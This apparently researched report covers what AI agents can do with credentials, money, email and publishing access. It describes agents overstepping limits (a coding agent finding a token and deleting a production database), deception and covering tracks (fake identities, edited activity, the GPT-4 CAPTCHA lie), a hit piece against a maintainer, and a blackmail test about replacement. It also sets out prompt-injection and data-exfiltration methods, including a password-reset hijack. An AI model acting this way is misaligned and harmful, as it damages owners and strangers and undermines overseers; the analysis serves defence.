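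Storing a backup separately doesn't protect it if one credential can delete both the backup and the original. Railway recommends exporting the database nightly to a storage bucket, either at Railway or with another company. A bucket at Railway would survive the deletion of the volume, but a token that can manage everything in the account could presumably delete the bucket as well. An export stored with another company, under a key that the agent never has, is safer, though it may still be up to a day out of date. Railway also advises customers to practise restoring the export, since an untested backup may not work.

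A delay before deletion gives people time to object. Railway now holds deleted volumes for 48 hours and emails the customer a link to restore them. That window can fall entirely within a weekend, since a volume deleted on Friday evening expires on Sunday evening. The delay must also cover every way of destroying the data. A helper replying to *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, explained that the grace period covered a deleted volume but apparently not one that the customer had wiped.

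Confirmation helps only if it comes from someone other than the agent. A box that asks the user to type the volume's name will stop a person who clicked the wrong button, but an agent can fill it in. Approval through a separate account or device is harder to bypass. Railway's dashboard agent stages destructive changes until the user reviews them, and this seems to have worked for one customer. The customer reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026) that the agent had erased a volume with no backup. Railway's automated support replied that the screenshots showed both the deletion and the replacement volume as "Discarded", so neither change had taken effect.

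### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds, with a single call to its hosting company, Railway. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, when nobody knew whether Railway could recover the data. Abdelwahab gave Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after the data was recovered.

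According to Crane, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It hit a mismatched credential during a routine task in staging, searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to delete a volume. Crane and Abdelwahab agree that nobody had asked it to delete anything. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a model composes such an explanation afterwards and may produce one that is merely plausible. It does show that written rules against destructive commands did not prevent the deletion.

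#### The token

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach the service. He says he did not know it could also delete volumes. He also says Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says the token had account-wide scope, the broadest available, and that narrower tokens existed, though Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious.

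Railway's current documentation largely reconciles the two. An account token works across everything the user can reach, a workspace token works in one workspace, and a project token works in one environment of one project, such as staging. Except for OAuth tokens, the documentation lists no way to restrict a token to particular operations, such as managing domains. So Crane seems to have been right that tokens can't be limited by operation, but wrong that they can't be limited by environment. Before the incident, a customer called mariocodesforfun had asked on Railway's forum whether read-only tokens existed, and learned that a token inherits its user's access. A customer could therefore get a weaker token by creating a user with a weaker role.

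A project token limited to staging would have stopped this deletion. But if Crane needed to manage the live service's domains, he needed a token that worked in production, and a production project token might have allowed the same call. Choosing the right scope from those Railway offered may therefore not have prevented the deletion.

#### The missing delay and the backups

Railway's dashboard already waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, but the older API route that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway also acknowledged this immediate deletion in its reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and delayed the deletion of backups too.

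Crane wrote that the volume's backups had disappeared with it and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. He restored that copy and spent Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails as customers arrived to collect cars. A Railway user, tlonny, had earlier asked how to avoid losing production and its backups together, in the forum post *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*.

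Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He also says Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, but not whether the recovered data came from those or from the volume's own backups. According to him, PocketOS got all of its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April post announcing the recovery and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Whichever backups were used, the agent's call had not destroyed every copy, but PocketOS could not restore the data without Railway's staff.

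#### Where press versions differ

Some reports describe a permanent loss. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that the call wiped out months of data. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026) reported that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, but still quoted Crane's earlier statement that three months of reservations were gone. It also wrongly stated that Anthropic operates Cursor; Anthropic only supplies the model.

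Other retellings differ from the first-hand accounts on how the agent got its access, which matters more here. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* says PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure and let it operate with production-level access. In an essay on the case, Bassill writes that the agent ran under standard developer credentials and acted on an instruction that the founder didn't realise it would treat as a command. Both first-hand accounts say the agent found a token itself, which makes this a case of an agent obtaining access it hadn't been granted.

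The PocketOS case supports the claim about access fairly well. The agent needed some skill to find a token and compose a valid request, but it did the damage with a single call, and being able to work coherently for days would not have added to the harm. The agent's judgement was also at fault, and a better model might have stopped to ask. Crane lists several other destructive incidents involving Cursor.

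### How much permission goes unused

The PocketOS token had been able to delete volumes since Crane created it, but he had never used it for that. Parkinson and colleagues cite two widely quoted figures that suggest such unused permissions are normal: cloud identities use only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows are over-privileged. Both figures predate the current generation of agents, and neither measures quite what it seems to.

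The 1% comes from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, published on 28 March 2023. Microsoft drew on more than 500 risk assessments of organisations using its own cloud, Amazon's and Google's. It defined the "permissions gap" as the difference between the permissions an identity holds and those it uses. An identity may be a person or a piece of software, and software identities outnumbered people ten to one. The report doesn't say how Microsoft chose the organisations, over what period it counted use, or how it averaged the results. It also promotes a Microsoft product for removing unused permissions.

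The definitions explain part of the low figure. More than 60% of the identities had used no permissions in 90 days. If the 1% is an average over all identities, the active ones must have averaged at least 2.5%. More than half of the identities were "super admins", with access to every permission and every resource. Since the three clouds had over 40,000 permissions in total, an identity that held them all would have to use more than 400 to reach 1%. A low percentage is to be expected when so many identities have every permission, and the number of super admins is arguably the more worrying result.

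Two other editions of Microsoft's report give similar figures. The 2021 *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* used assessments of more than 150 organisations and found that over 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. The 2024 edition put use at 2% in 2023, across 209 million identities belonging to customers of the same product. The samples differ, so the rise from 1% to 2% may not be an improvement. All three editions come from one seller, but each found that most cloud permissions go unused.

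The GitHub figure has a better-documented method and a narrower meaning. Koishybayev and colleagues, who presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022, searched public records of GitHub activity from 2019 to July 2021 for projects in which an automated GitHub account had been active. They then downloaded 447,238 workflow files from 213,854 of those projects. At the time, a workflow could change its project's code unless its file contained a "permissions" field that set something else. About 900 files, or 0.2%, had that field, and the researchers counted the other 99.8% as over-privileged.

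That is a count of unchanged defaults. The researchers did not check what each workflow needed, so a workflow that had to edit the code and kept the default would still count as over-privileged. Such workflows were probably overrepresented in the sample, because the search favoured projects whose workflows had changed the project or called GitHub's services. The result is good evidence that almost nobody narrows a broad default, but much weaker evidence that almost no workflow needed one.

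Developers' habits have improved somewhat since then. In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin found that the share of workflows with no stated permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024, measured on the same 18,938 workflows. They studied popular, active projects, so the difference between the earlier 99.8% and their 84.7% may not reflect progress.

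### Dormant permissions in an agent's hands

Unused permissions have always been useful to thieves, but they were mostly harmless in the hands of their legitimate holders. The reasons for this don't carry over well to agents. A conventional program does only what its code specifies. If PocketOS had given its token to a script that added domains, the script would only have added domains, because nothing in its code called for deleting a volume. A person with the same token could have deleted one but would have had no reason to, and would probably have hesitated. Bassill notes that senior engineers hesitate before destroying production data and know they could lose their jobs. He argues that giving an agent an engineer's credentials does not give it the engineer's judgement.

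An agent chooses which calls to make as it works, based on how it interprets the task, so it may use any permission it has. Some evidence suggests that agents use more authority than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which a less privileged tool would have sufficed. Six of the 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. The test measured which tools the agents chose, not any resulting damage.

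An agent can have far more permissions than it needs, even for a small job. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one project, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can access.

Records of past use are also a less reliable guide to the permissions an agent needs than they are for conventional software. Microsoft recommends trimming permissions to match past activity, which suits software that does the same thing every day. A general-purpose agent's tasks keep changing, so an administrator who removes every unused permission will break some legitimate tasks. But a clean record does not make it safe to leave unused permissions in place. Until 24 April, for example, the PocketOS token's history would have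 shown only changes to domains.

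## Authority to spend and move money

An owner can back up a database but not money. Recovering a payment sent to the wrong person depends on the recipient, a bank or a court. The loss an agent can cause therefore depends on the type of payment it can make as well as the amount.

### Ways of giving an agent money

The simplest way to give an agent authority to spend is to let it use a stored card, which gives it access to the card's whole credit limit. The bank that issued the card can also create a single-use card number, usually with a maximum amount.

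A business can give its agent an API key from its payment processor, the company that handles its card payments. With a full key, the agent can issue refunds and charge customers' saved cards, which puts customers' money at risk as well as the firm's. An agent with rights over a company bank account can send transfers, and one with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can transfer everything in it.

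The time limits below are typical of card-network rules and US banking practice, and other countries' rules differ.

| What the agent holds | Who can stop a payment | Who can reverse it, and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Stored card | The issuer, by declining it | The issuer, if the cardholder disputes it, often within about 120 days |
| Single-use card number | The issuer, and the number expires after one payment | As for a stored card |
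| Payment processor's API key | The processor, or the firm by revoking the key | Customers can dispute wrongful charges, but the firm can rarely recall a wrongful refund |
| Bank account: batch transfer (ACH) | The bank, before it sends the batch | The bank, within five banking days, for duplicates and wrong amounts or recipients |
| Bank account: wire or instant transfer | The bank, before it sends the money | Normally nobody, unless the recipient agrees or a court orders it |
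| Cryptocurrency wallet key | Any co-signer the wallet requires | Nobody, once the network confirms the transfer |

Even when a payment can be reversed, the victim may not recover the money. A bank can try to reverse an ACH transfer, but the recipient may have emptied the account. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens pegged to a currency, can sometimes freeze them at a thief's address if they act before the thief moves them.

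Card disputes work better for fraud and missing goods than for bad decisions. If an agent buys the wrong printer from an honest shop, the user may have to rely on the shop's returns policy. Under US rules for debit cards and bank transfers, a consumer who gives another person a card has generally authorised that person's payments until the consumer tells the bank otherwise. It is unclear how this applies to an AI agent, which is not a person. *AI Agent Payment Authorization*, a guide from the payments vendor Spark, describes a similar gap in corporate card programmes, which are designed for a human cardholder who can be held accountable. The guide's simplest arrangement is a dedicated account that the owner funds in advance, which limits the loss to the deposit.

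### How a payment mandate works

A payment mandate is a signed record of what an agent may buy or pay, for whom and up to what amount. The best-documented scheme is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open standard that Google announced in September 2025. Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026).

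AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a worked example in which an agent buys a limited-edition sneaker for an absent user:

1. The user tells the shopping agent what to buy, and the agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of that sneaker from one merchant. The payment mandate allows a payment of up to $200 to that merchant for that order.
2. A "trusted surface", which must be ordinary software without a language model, shows the drafts to the user. After the user confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, it signs them. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and in this example they expire after an hour.
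3. The user leaves. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with a price of $199.
4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates, one for this exact order and one for this exact payment, and signs them with its own key. Both contain a hash of the merchant's checkout, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the order.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the user's payment details. The provider checks the signatures, the amount and the payee, and issues a token for this purchase.
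6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the merchant. The merchant checks that the order is the one it signed and that it meets the user's conditions. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The card's issuer approves or declines the payment, and the agent receives signed receipts.

Aviv and colleagues note that AP2 does not define or alter how issuers process payments. The payment request may include a signal that an agent is involved, and the issuer can ask the user to confirm through an existing check such as 3-D Secure, the extra step many online shops use. If the user stays for the whole purchase, the trusted surface shows the finished order and the user approves it directly, so open mandates are unnecessary.

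AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign on the user's behalf with its own key, so "signed by the user" can be misleading. When the company signs, the merchant and the credential provider rely on it to have obtained the user's consent.

### What a manipulated agent can still do

AP2's design assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and aims to limit the damage. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, checking constraints ensures that the worst-case effects are "strictly bounded".

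Suppose a user's mandate allows an agent to spend up to $200 on running shoes and to choose the shoes and the shop. A hostile product page could persuade the agent to pay $199 for a pair worth $40. Every signature would be valid and every check would pass, but the limit would keep the user's loss below $200. A mandate that also names the product and the merchant leaves less room for manipulation. Even then, a manipulated agent could tell the merchant about the $200 limit, which the merchant has no need to know, and the merchant could raise its price to match.

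A greater weakness is that the agent drafts the mandate. An agent that has already read a hostile page could propose a limit of $2,000 or leave out the list of permitted payees. The trusted surface would display the mandate accurately, but the user would have to notice the problem, and people who approve many such requests tend to stop reading them. Aviv and colleagues conclude that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has already manipulated what the agent saw. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) identified the same gap in the first version of AP2, which strictly controlled what the agent executed but not how it reached its decisions. According to Aviv and colleagues' summary of that study, prompt injection changed the agent's product rankings and leaked user data despite the signed mandates.

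The limits are also optional. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) found that AP2's sample agent for user-present purchases creates both mandates without constraints. This matters less than it would if the user were absent, because a user who is present sees the exact order before approving it. But a developer who starts from that sample gets no automatic limit if the user approves a bad order.

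An agent might also use one open mandate for more purchases than the user intended. A payment mandate can permit repeat payments at a set frequency, with an optional limit on their number. If a mandate does not permit repeat payments, the agent must not sign a second purchase under it until it has a receipt rejecting the first. But AP2's security guidance places this duty on the "non-deterministic portion" of the agent, which an attacker can mislead through prompt injection. Under the guidance, credential providers, card networks and processors "may" reject overlapping mandates but do not have to. A manipulated agent might sign several $200 purchases under a mandate meant for one, and some could go through if these companies did not compare them.

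### Adoption, and how Visa's scheme differs

AP2 is still closer to a standard in development than a working payment system. In August 2026, Aviv and colleagues reported that they had found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own. They listed 48 threats, rated eight of them as high risk in at least one of five possible set-ups, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. The attacks show what can go wrong in a plausible system, but not how often it would happen in commercial use.

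Google has handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which is developing specifications for payments by agents. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a framework it developed with Google to work with AP2. It has similar constraints, which Borthwick lists in a draft internet standard: permitted merchants and items, payees, amounts, budgets and recurrence. According to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*, when the user is away, the framework gives merchants enough information to decide whether to ask for further confirmation.

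Visa's Intelligent Commerce gives the card network more of the control. According to Visa's developer documentation, the user enrols a card and receives a token specific to one agent. They then approve a purchase instruction with a passkey, a login secret stored on a phone or computer. The agent can enter the resulting payment details in the merchant's ordinary guest checkout form. The merchant can therefore apparently accept the payment without processing a mandate, whereas AP2 requires the merchant to check one. That should make Visa's scheme easier to adopt, but the merchant may have no signed list of permitted items to compare with the order. Visa also controls which companies can take part, because agent providers must complete its onboarding, certification and security requirements before they can use the live system.

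Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect gives businesses a single connection to several agent-payment systems. When The Paypers published *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments*, the product was in pilot with partners including Amazon's cloud business, and wider availability was expected during 2026. On 22 November the head of Visa's crypto unit announced a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

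### Loss before anyone intervenes

A simple formula gives the most an agent can spend before someone stops it:

exposure = the smallest of: balance; total budget; cap per payment × payments per minute × minutes to detection

Suppose an agent can send up to $500 per payment and make 20 payments a minute, and its owner takes 30 minutes to notice a problem. The third term, the most the agent can send before the owner notices, is $500 × 20 × 30 = $300,000. If the account holds at least that much and has no total budget, the exposure is $300,000. A daily budget of $2,000 reduces it to $2,000.

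At that pace the agent would use up the budget in about 12 seconds, so detecting the problem in 3 minutes instead of 30 would save nothing. Without the budget, faster detection would cut the exposure from $300,000 to $30,000. The formula omits task length because sending the same payment 600 times requires no more skill than sending it once.

Each term can fail to limit the loss. The balance must include any overdraft or credit line, and it does not limit an agent that can charge customers' saved cards. A daily budget resets, so an attack that runs past midnight could take $4,000. Dakota, a payments company, warns in its documentation that if every payee has a separate budget, adding a payee increases the total an agent can spend. Its software therefore blocks new payees unless the rule also has an overall limit on the amount or number of payments.

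A budget that covers several payments works only if someone adds them up accurately. In AP2, the budget check adds each new payment to the earlier ones under the same mandate, which is easy if one company sees them all. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases may fit the budget and the fourth may exceed it, even though the card is still valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. If the agent could use two cards and each issuer counted only its own payments, the agent could spend $600 a month.

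EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical specifications for card payments, released a draft framework for this problem on 1 September and consulted on it until 30 September. The framework proposes "Intent Services", shared records of what a consumer has authorised, which the companies involved could consult before, during and after a payment. It is meant as a basis for possible specifications, so it does not yet provide a working shared total.

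Even a correct total won't keep spending within the intended budget if the limit is wrong. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, and the sneaker mandate writes $200 as 20000. But another example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. The definition of the total budget does not specify a unit, and its example is 1000.00. If one developer wrote a $1,000 budget in cents, as 100000, and another company's software read that number as dollars, the limit would become $100,000.

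The formula counts all the money that leaves, including any the owner later recovers. The owner might recover much of the $300,000 through disputes if the agent paid it by card to fraudulent shops, but would probably lose nearly all of it if the agent sent it from a cryptocurrency wallet.

### Losses from agents' wallets

The clearest documented losses involve cryptocurrency, where transfers are public and irreversible. In March 2025 an attacker took 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, from a wallet linked to aixbt, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency markets. Its developer, who uses the name rxbt, said the attacker had broken into the agent's control dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which triggered the transfer. By that account nobody had tricked the model, so a model better at recognising manipulation might not have helped. A spending limit that could not be changed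 from the dashboard would have reduced the loss, and so would requiring a second signature for large transfers.

The other case was Freysa, a public game whose organisers gave an AI agent a wallet in November 2024 and instructed it never to release the money. People could pay to send the agent messages. After 481 failed attempts, one participant told the agent that its function for approving transfers was for receiving money, then offered to contribute $100. The agent called the function to accept the contribution, and this sent the participant the whole prize of about $47,000.

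The organisers expected someone to win eventually, so the Freysa loss is weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed elsewhere. Both cases date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may resist such messages better. Freysa does clearly show the effect of the permission the agent was given. One call could empty the wallet, and the only rule against doing so was an instruction to the model.

These cases are probably not representative of how agents lose money. Anyone can see a wallet being emptied, but a company whose agent overpays a supplier or issues mistaken refunds has little reason to disclose it.

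### Money as a route to more access

An agent with a budget can also buy access that nobody gave it directly. Cloud companies rent computers to customers with a valid payment card. At an assumed price of $4 an hour for an AI chip, $2,000 a day would rent about 20 chips around the clock. The agent could then run more software, including copies of itself if it had the necessary files, on machines its operator does not know about.

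AP2's samples include payments through x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for a web service as part of its request. Payment can then replace an account or an API key, so a program with a wallet key may be able to use many services that the key's owner never considered.

An agent with money can also pay people to do what software cannot. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it described a safety test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The evaluators assisted with parts of the test, so it did not show that GPT-4 could hire people on its own. Models have since become much more capable, and paying a worker is easier than the other steps in hiring one.

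Spending limits do little to stop an agent from buying more access, since a small server may cost only $20 a month. A list of permitted payees does more, because an agent that can pay only three named suppliers cannot rent a server unless one of them rents out servers. An agent that can pay anyone does not have closed permissions in the sense used earlier, however small its budget, because some of its payments can lead to more access.

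### How much authority could harm more than one firm

Past errors and thefts give a rough sense of scale. In August 2020 Citibank staff meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent about $900 million. Some lenders kept roughly $500 million until an appeals court sided with Citibank two years later. In 2016 thieves used Bangladesh Bank's credentials for SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for payment instructions, to request transfers of nearly $1 billion from the bank's account in New York. Most of the requests failed, but about $81 million reached the thieves' accounts in the Philippines, most of which disappeared. Neither event caused a wider financial crisis, although Citibank's mistake was more than 8,000 times as large as the aixbt theft.

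The amount of money an agent controls is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to the harm it could cause. An agent would be more likely to harm many firms if it controlled money that they all needed on a particular day, such as the wages a payroll company pays for thousands of employers or the payments banks use to settle with one another. Many small grants could also add up to a large risk if they were all under one key. If an agent provider's key could sign $200 mandates for a million users, someone who stole it might expose them to $200 million in purchases, unless the payment companies noticed. Automated trading can also cause market-wide losses through its effect on prices.

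No AI agent is publicly known to hold unsupervised authority on that scale. This is only weak evidence that none does, because banks and payment processors do not have to publish what their agents are allowed to do.

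## Email, messaging and publishing accounts

An agent with no rights over a bank account can still move money by persuading someone who has them. Suppose it emails a clerk from the finance director's account and asks her to pay an invoice today. The clerk logs in with her own credential, passes the bank's checks and sends the money. The director's email account cannot make payments, but the clerk treats a message from it as an instruction. The ability to send messages as someone else is therefore a form of authority. It is hard to list in an inventory of permissions because its reach depends on what the recipients can do and how readily they comply.

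### A mailbox as a key to other accounts

Most online services let users reset a forgotten password through a link emailed to the registered address, and whoever opens the link can choose the new password. Access to a mailbox therefore works as a credential for every account whose password can be reset through it.

An agent that can read the owner's email and use a web browser could take over an account that allows password resets by email in about four steps: request the reset, read the email, open the link and choose a password. If it can also delete mail, it can remove the messages that would alert the owner. An outsider can request the reset by typing the owner's address into a "forgot password" form, and then only needs the agent to pass on the link.

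Some accounts give access to many others. If a mailbox receives password resets for a business's account with its domain registrar, an intruder who controls the mailbox could redirect the mail for every address at that domain, then reset the passwords of everyone who uses those addresses.

A second login step that doesn't go through email, such as a hardware key, usually prevents an agent from using a mailbox to get into other accounts. Many employers also handle staff logins centrally, so access to a work mailbox may open fewer accounts than access to a personal one. Making the agent's access read-only doesn't help much, because it can still read password-reset links.

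### Messages that people act on

Criminals have long made money by writing as someone the victim trusts. In 2024, the FBI received about 21,000 complaints of "business email compromise", with reported losses of about $2.8 billion, or roughly $130,000 per complaint. These were mainly frauds by people, but they give an idea of how much money a fraudster can take by using a trusted address.

One message can also go to many people. If 200 employees receive a request and each independently has a 2% chance of complying, the chance that at least one complies is about 98%. Real employees do not decide independently, since the first to become suspicious may warn the rest.

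Even a narrow permission to send email can let a stranger send messages in a company's name. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, describes tests of customer-service chatbots by Inti De Ceukelaire of the security firm Intigriti. Many chatbots can email a customer a transcript of the conversation. De Ceukelaire forged a sender's address so that a chatbot treated him as a genuine customer, and typed an instruction into the chat. The chatbot then sent someone else what was in effect a phishing email. Because the message came from the company's own support mailbox, it would probably have passed checks for forged senders.

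An agent can disclose private information without an attacker's involvement. In *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (2026), Heaton recounts how Shane Mac, who runs a software company, set up an agent to report each month on his personal bank accounts. He gave it read-only access to the accounts and told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first run, it posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses to his company's "Exec-team" channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Mac had connected his work Slack to a different agent, but all his agents shared the same connections. The read-only permission prevented the agent from moving his money, but only his instruction restricted where it could post the figures.

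### Publishing to many people at once

A publishing account reaches people its owner has never met, and the owner cannot fully take back what it publishes. Deleting a post does not remove screenshots and other copies, or undo what people have already done in response. In 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report explosions at the White House, and US share prices fell sharply, then recovered within minutes.

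Publishing software can put code directly onto other people's machines, because developers' tools download shared code, often automatically, from online libraries called package registries. In September 2025 an attacker used a fake support email to get a maintainer's login, then published malicious versions of 18 JavaScript packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. Developers noticed within hours, and the attacker seems to have stolen little. A registry can withdraw a malicious version but can't remove it from computers that have already installed it.

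AI agents have tried to reach software users by a similar route. The *Incident Report* (2026) from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a hacking test the institute ran in July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub, created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.

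The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. The conditions were also unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and some task prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed. AISI also cannot say when the agent understood that its targets were real. Still, the agent needed only an internet connection to start writing to strangers under invented names.

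### The MJ Rathbun case

The best-documented misuse of a publishing account by an agent in ordinary use occurred in February 2026. It involved matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, according to a maintainer's post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the code. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human who understands each new contribution. The agent then published an attack of about 1,100 words on him on its own blog and linked to it from the GitHub discussion.

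*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts by Shambaugh on The Shamblog, includes an account from the agent's anonymous operator. The operator had given the agent its own accounts and run it on an isolated virtual machine. The operator had also told it to blog frequently and, when it reported comments on its work, to respond without asking. A configuration file included instructions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down", but also not to "be an asshole". The separate accounts and virtual machine protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh, so a risk assessment limited to the operator's systems would have missed the harm to him.

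Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly one after another for a person to have written them. But the operator's account cannot be verified, and the only activity logs are on GitHub.

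The attack did not get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having. It did affect what some people thought of Shambaugh, who reports that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from him that an AI tool had invented, and later withdrew the article. The agent published an apology but left the attack online. Its operator kept it running for six more days, and it has since stopped posting on GitHub.

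The harm depended on both the agent's access and its ability. The agent had to research a stranger and write something persuasive, which a weaker model could not have done. But it did not need 59 hours to cause the harm, and an operator who reviewed each post before publication could have stopped it.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in something it reads and get it to collect the private data and send it to them.

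Removing any one of these three elements prevents the theft. An agent that cannot send anything out may obey the attacker, but the data stays where it is. If it reads only trusted text, an outsider has no way to instruct it, and if it holds nothing private, it has nothing to leak. But two elements are enough for harms other than data theft by outsiders. Mac's agent leaked his finances without reading anything hostile, and De Ceukelaire's chatbot trick did not depend on private data.

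An ordinary mailbox supplies all three. Suppose a freelance designer has an assistant that sorts her mail, answers routine enquiries and deletes spam:

1. An attacker enters her address in the "forgot password" form of the service where she stores her clients' files.
2. The service emails her a reset link.
3. The attacker emails her too, telling the assistant that she wants all password-reset messages forwarded to another address and then deleted. Willison uses a message much like this as his example.
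4. On its next round the assistant reads both emails. If the model follows the attacker's text, the runtime forwards the link and deletes the original.
5. The attacker opens the link, sets a new password and downloads the files.

The assistant has made two calls, both within its permissions. The designer could prevent this by removing any one of the three elements, but she would lose something by removing it.

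| What she removes | How | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant gets a separate mailbox for new enquiries | It cannot look up old conversations or invoices |
| Untrusted content | It sees only mail from people she knows | New clients must wait for her, and a known client's hacked account still gets through |
| The way out | It saves drafts and she sends them | Nobody gets a reply while she is asleep, and she has to read every draft |

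Willison considers an agent's ability to send data out usually the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful, but finding every route the data could take is harder. Opening a link or loading an image sends a request to a web server, and the requested address can contain stolen data. In May 2026 researchers showed that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak files through emails sent only to the user's own inbox. According to *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a collection from Willison's blog, the emails could contain external images, which sent data to an attacker when the user opened the messages.

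In another leak, Ayush Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer from Anthropic's Claude chatbot. A rule stopped Claude from visiting addresses it had made up, but it could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to spell out their user's name by following the links. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following such links.

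OpenAI released a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in June 2026 that limits outgoing network requests. The company's head of security recommended it for people at elevated risk but said it was not meant for everyone, because it gives up some functions. Most users therefore remain without these limits.

Restricting an agent to email does not make it safe, because a mailbox alone provides private data, text from strangers and a way to send messages. Okta, a company that sells software for managing logins and permissions, overlooks this when it argues that an agent restricted to one system is "safe but useless". Okta's account of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, better illustrates the risk. An attacker's email could make Copilot take data from a company's stored files and send it out through trusted Microsoft domains, without a user clicking anything. Copilot had permission for every step.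 Microsoft fixed the flaw in June 2025, before attackers used it widely.

Better models and filters reduce the risk, though Willison is suspicious of products that advertise stopping 95% of attacks. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 64% of the time. Recent results are much better. Trajectory Labs, a firm Anthropic hired, tested Claude Code in a mode where automated checks replace most requests for approval, and none of its 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against three 2026 models. But those attempts came from 72 scenarios, and even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, no successes in 72 would be consistent with about 4% of attacks working. Willison wants more independent confirmation and thinks the checks might miss a malicious package installed through a project's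 ordinary-looking set-up instructions.

### Blackmail by simulated company agents

An agent with email access might also misuse it without an outsider's help. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by placing its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and giving it access to internal emails. The model learned from the emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The researchers encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences of its response, and left it two real options, to accept replacement or to threaten to expose the affair.

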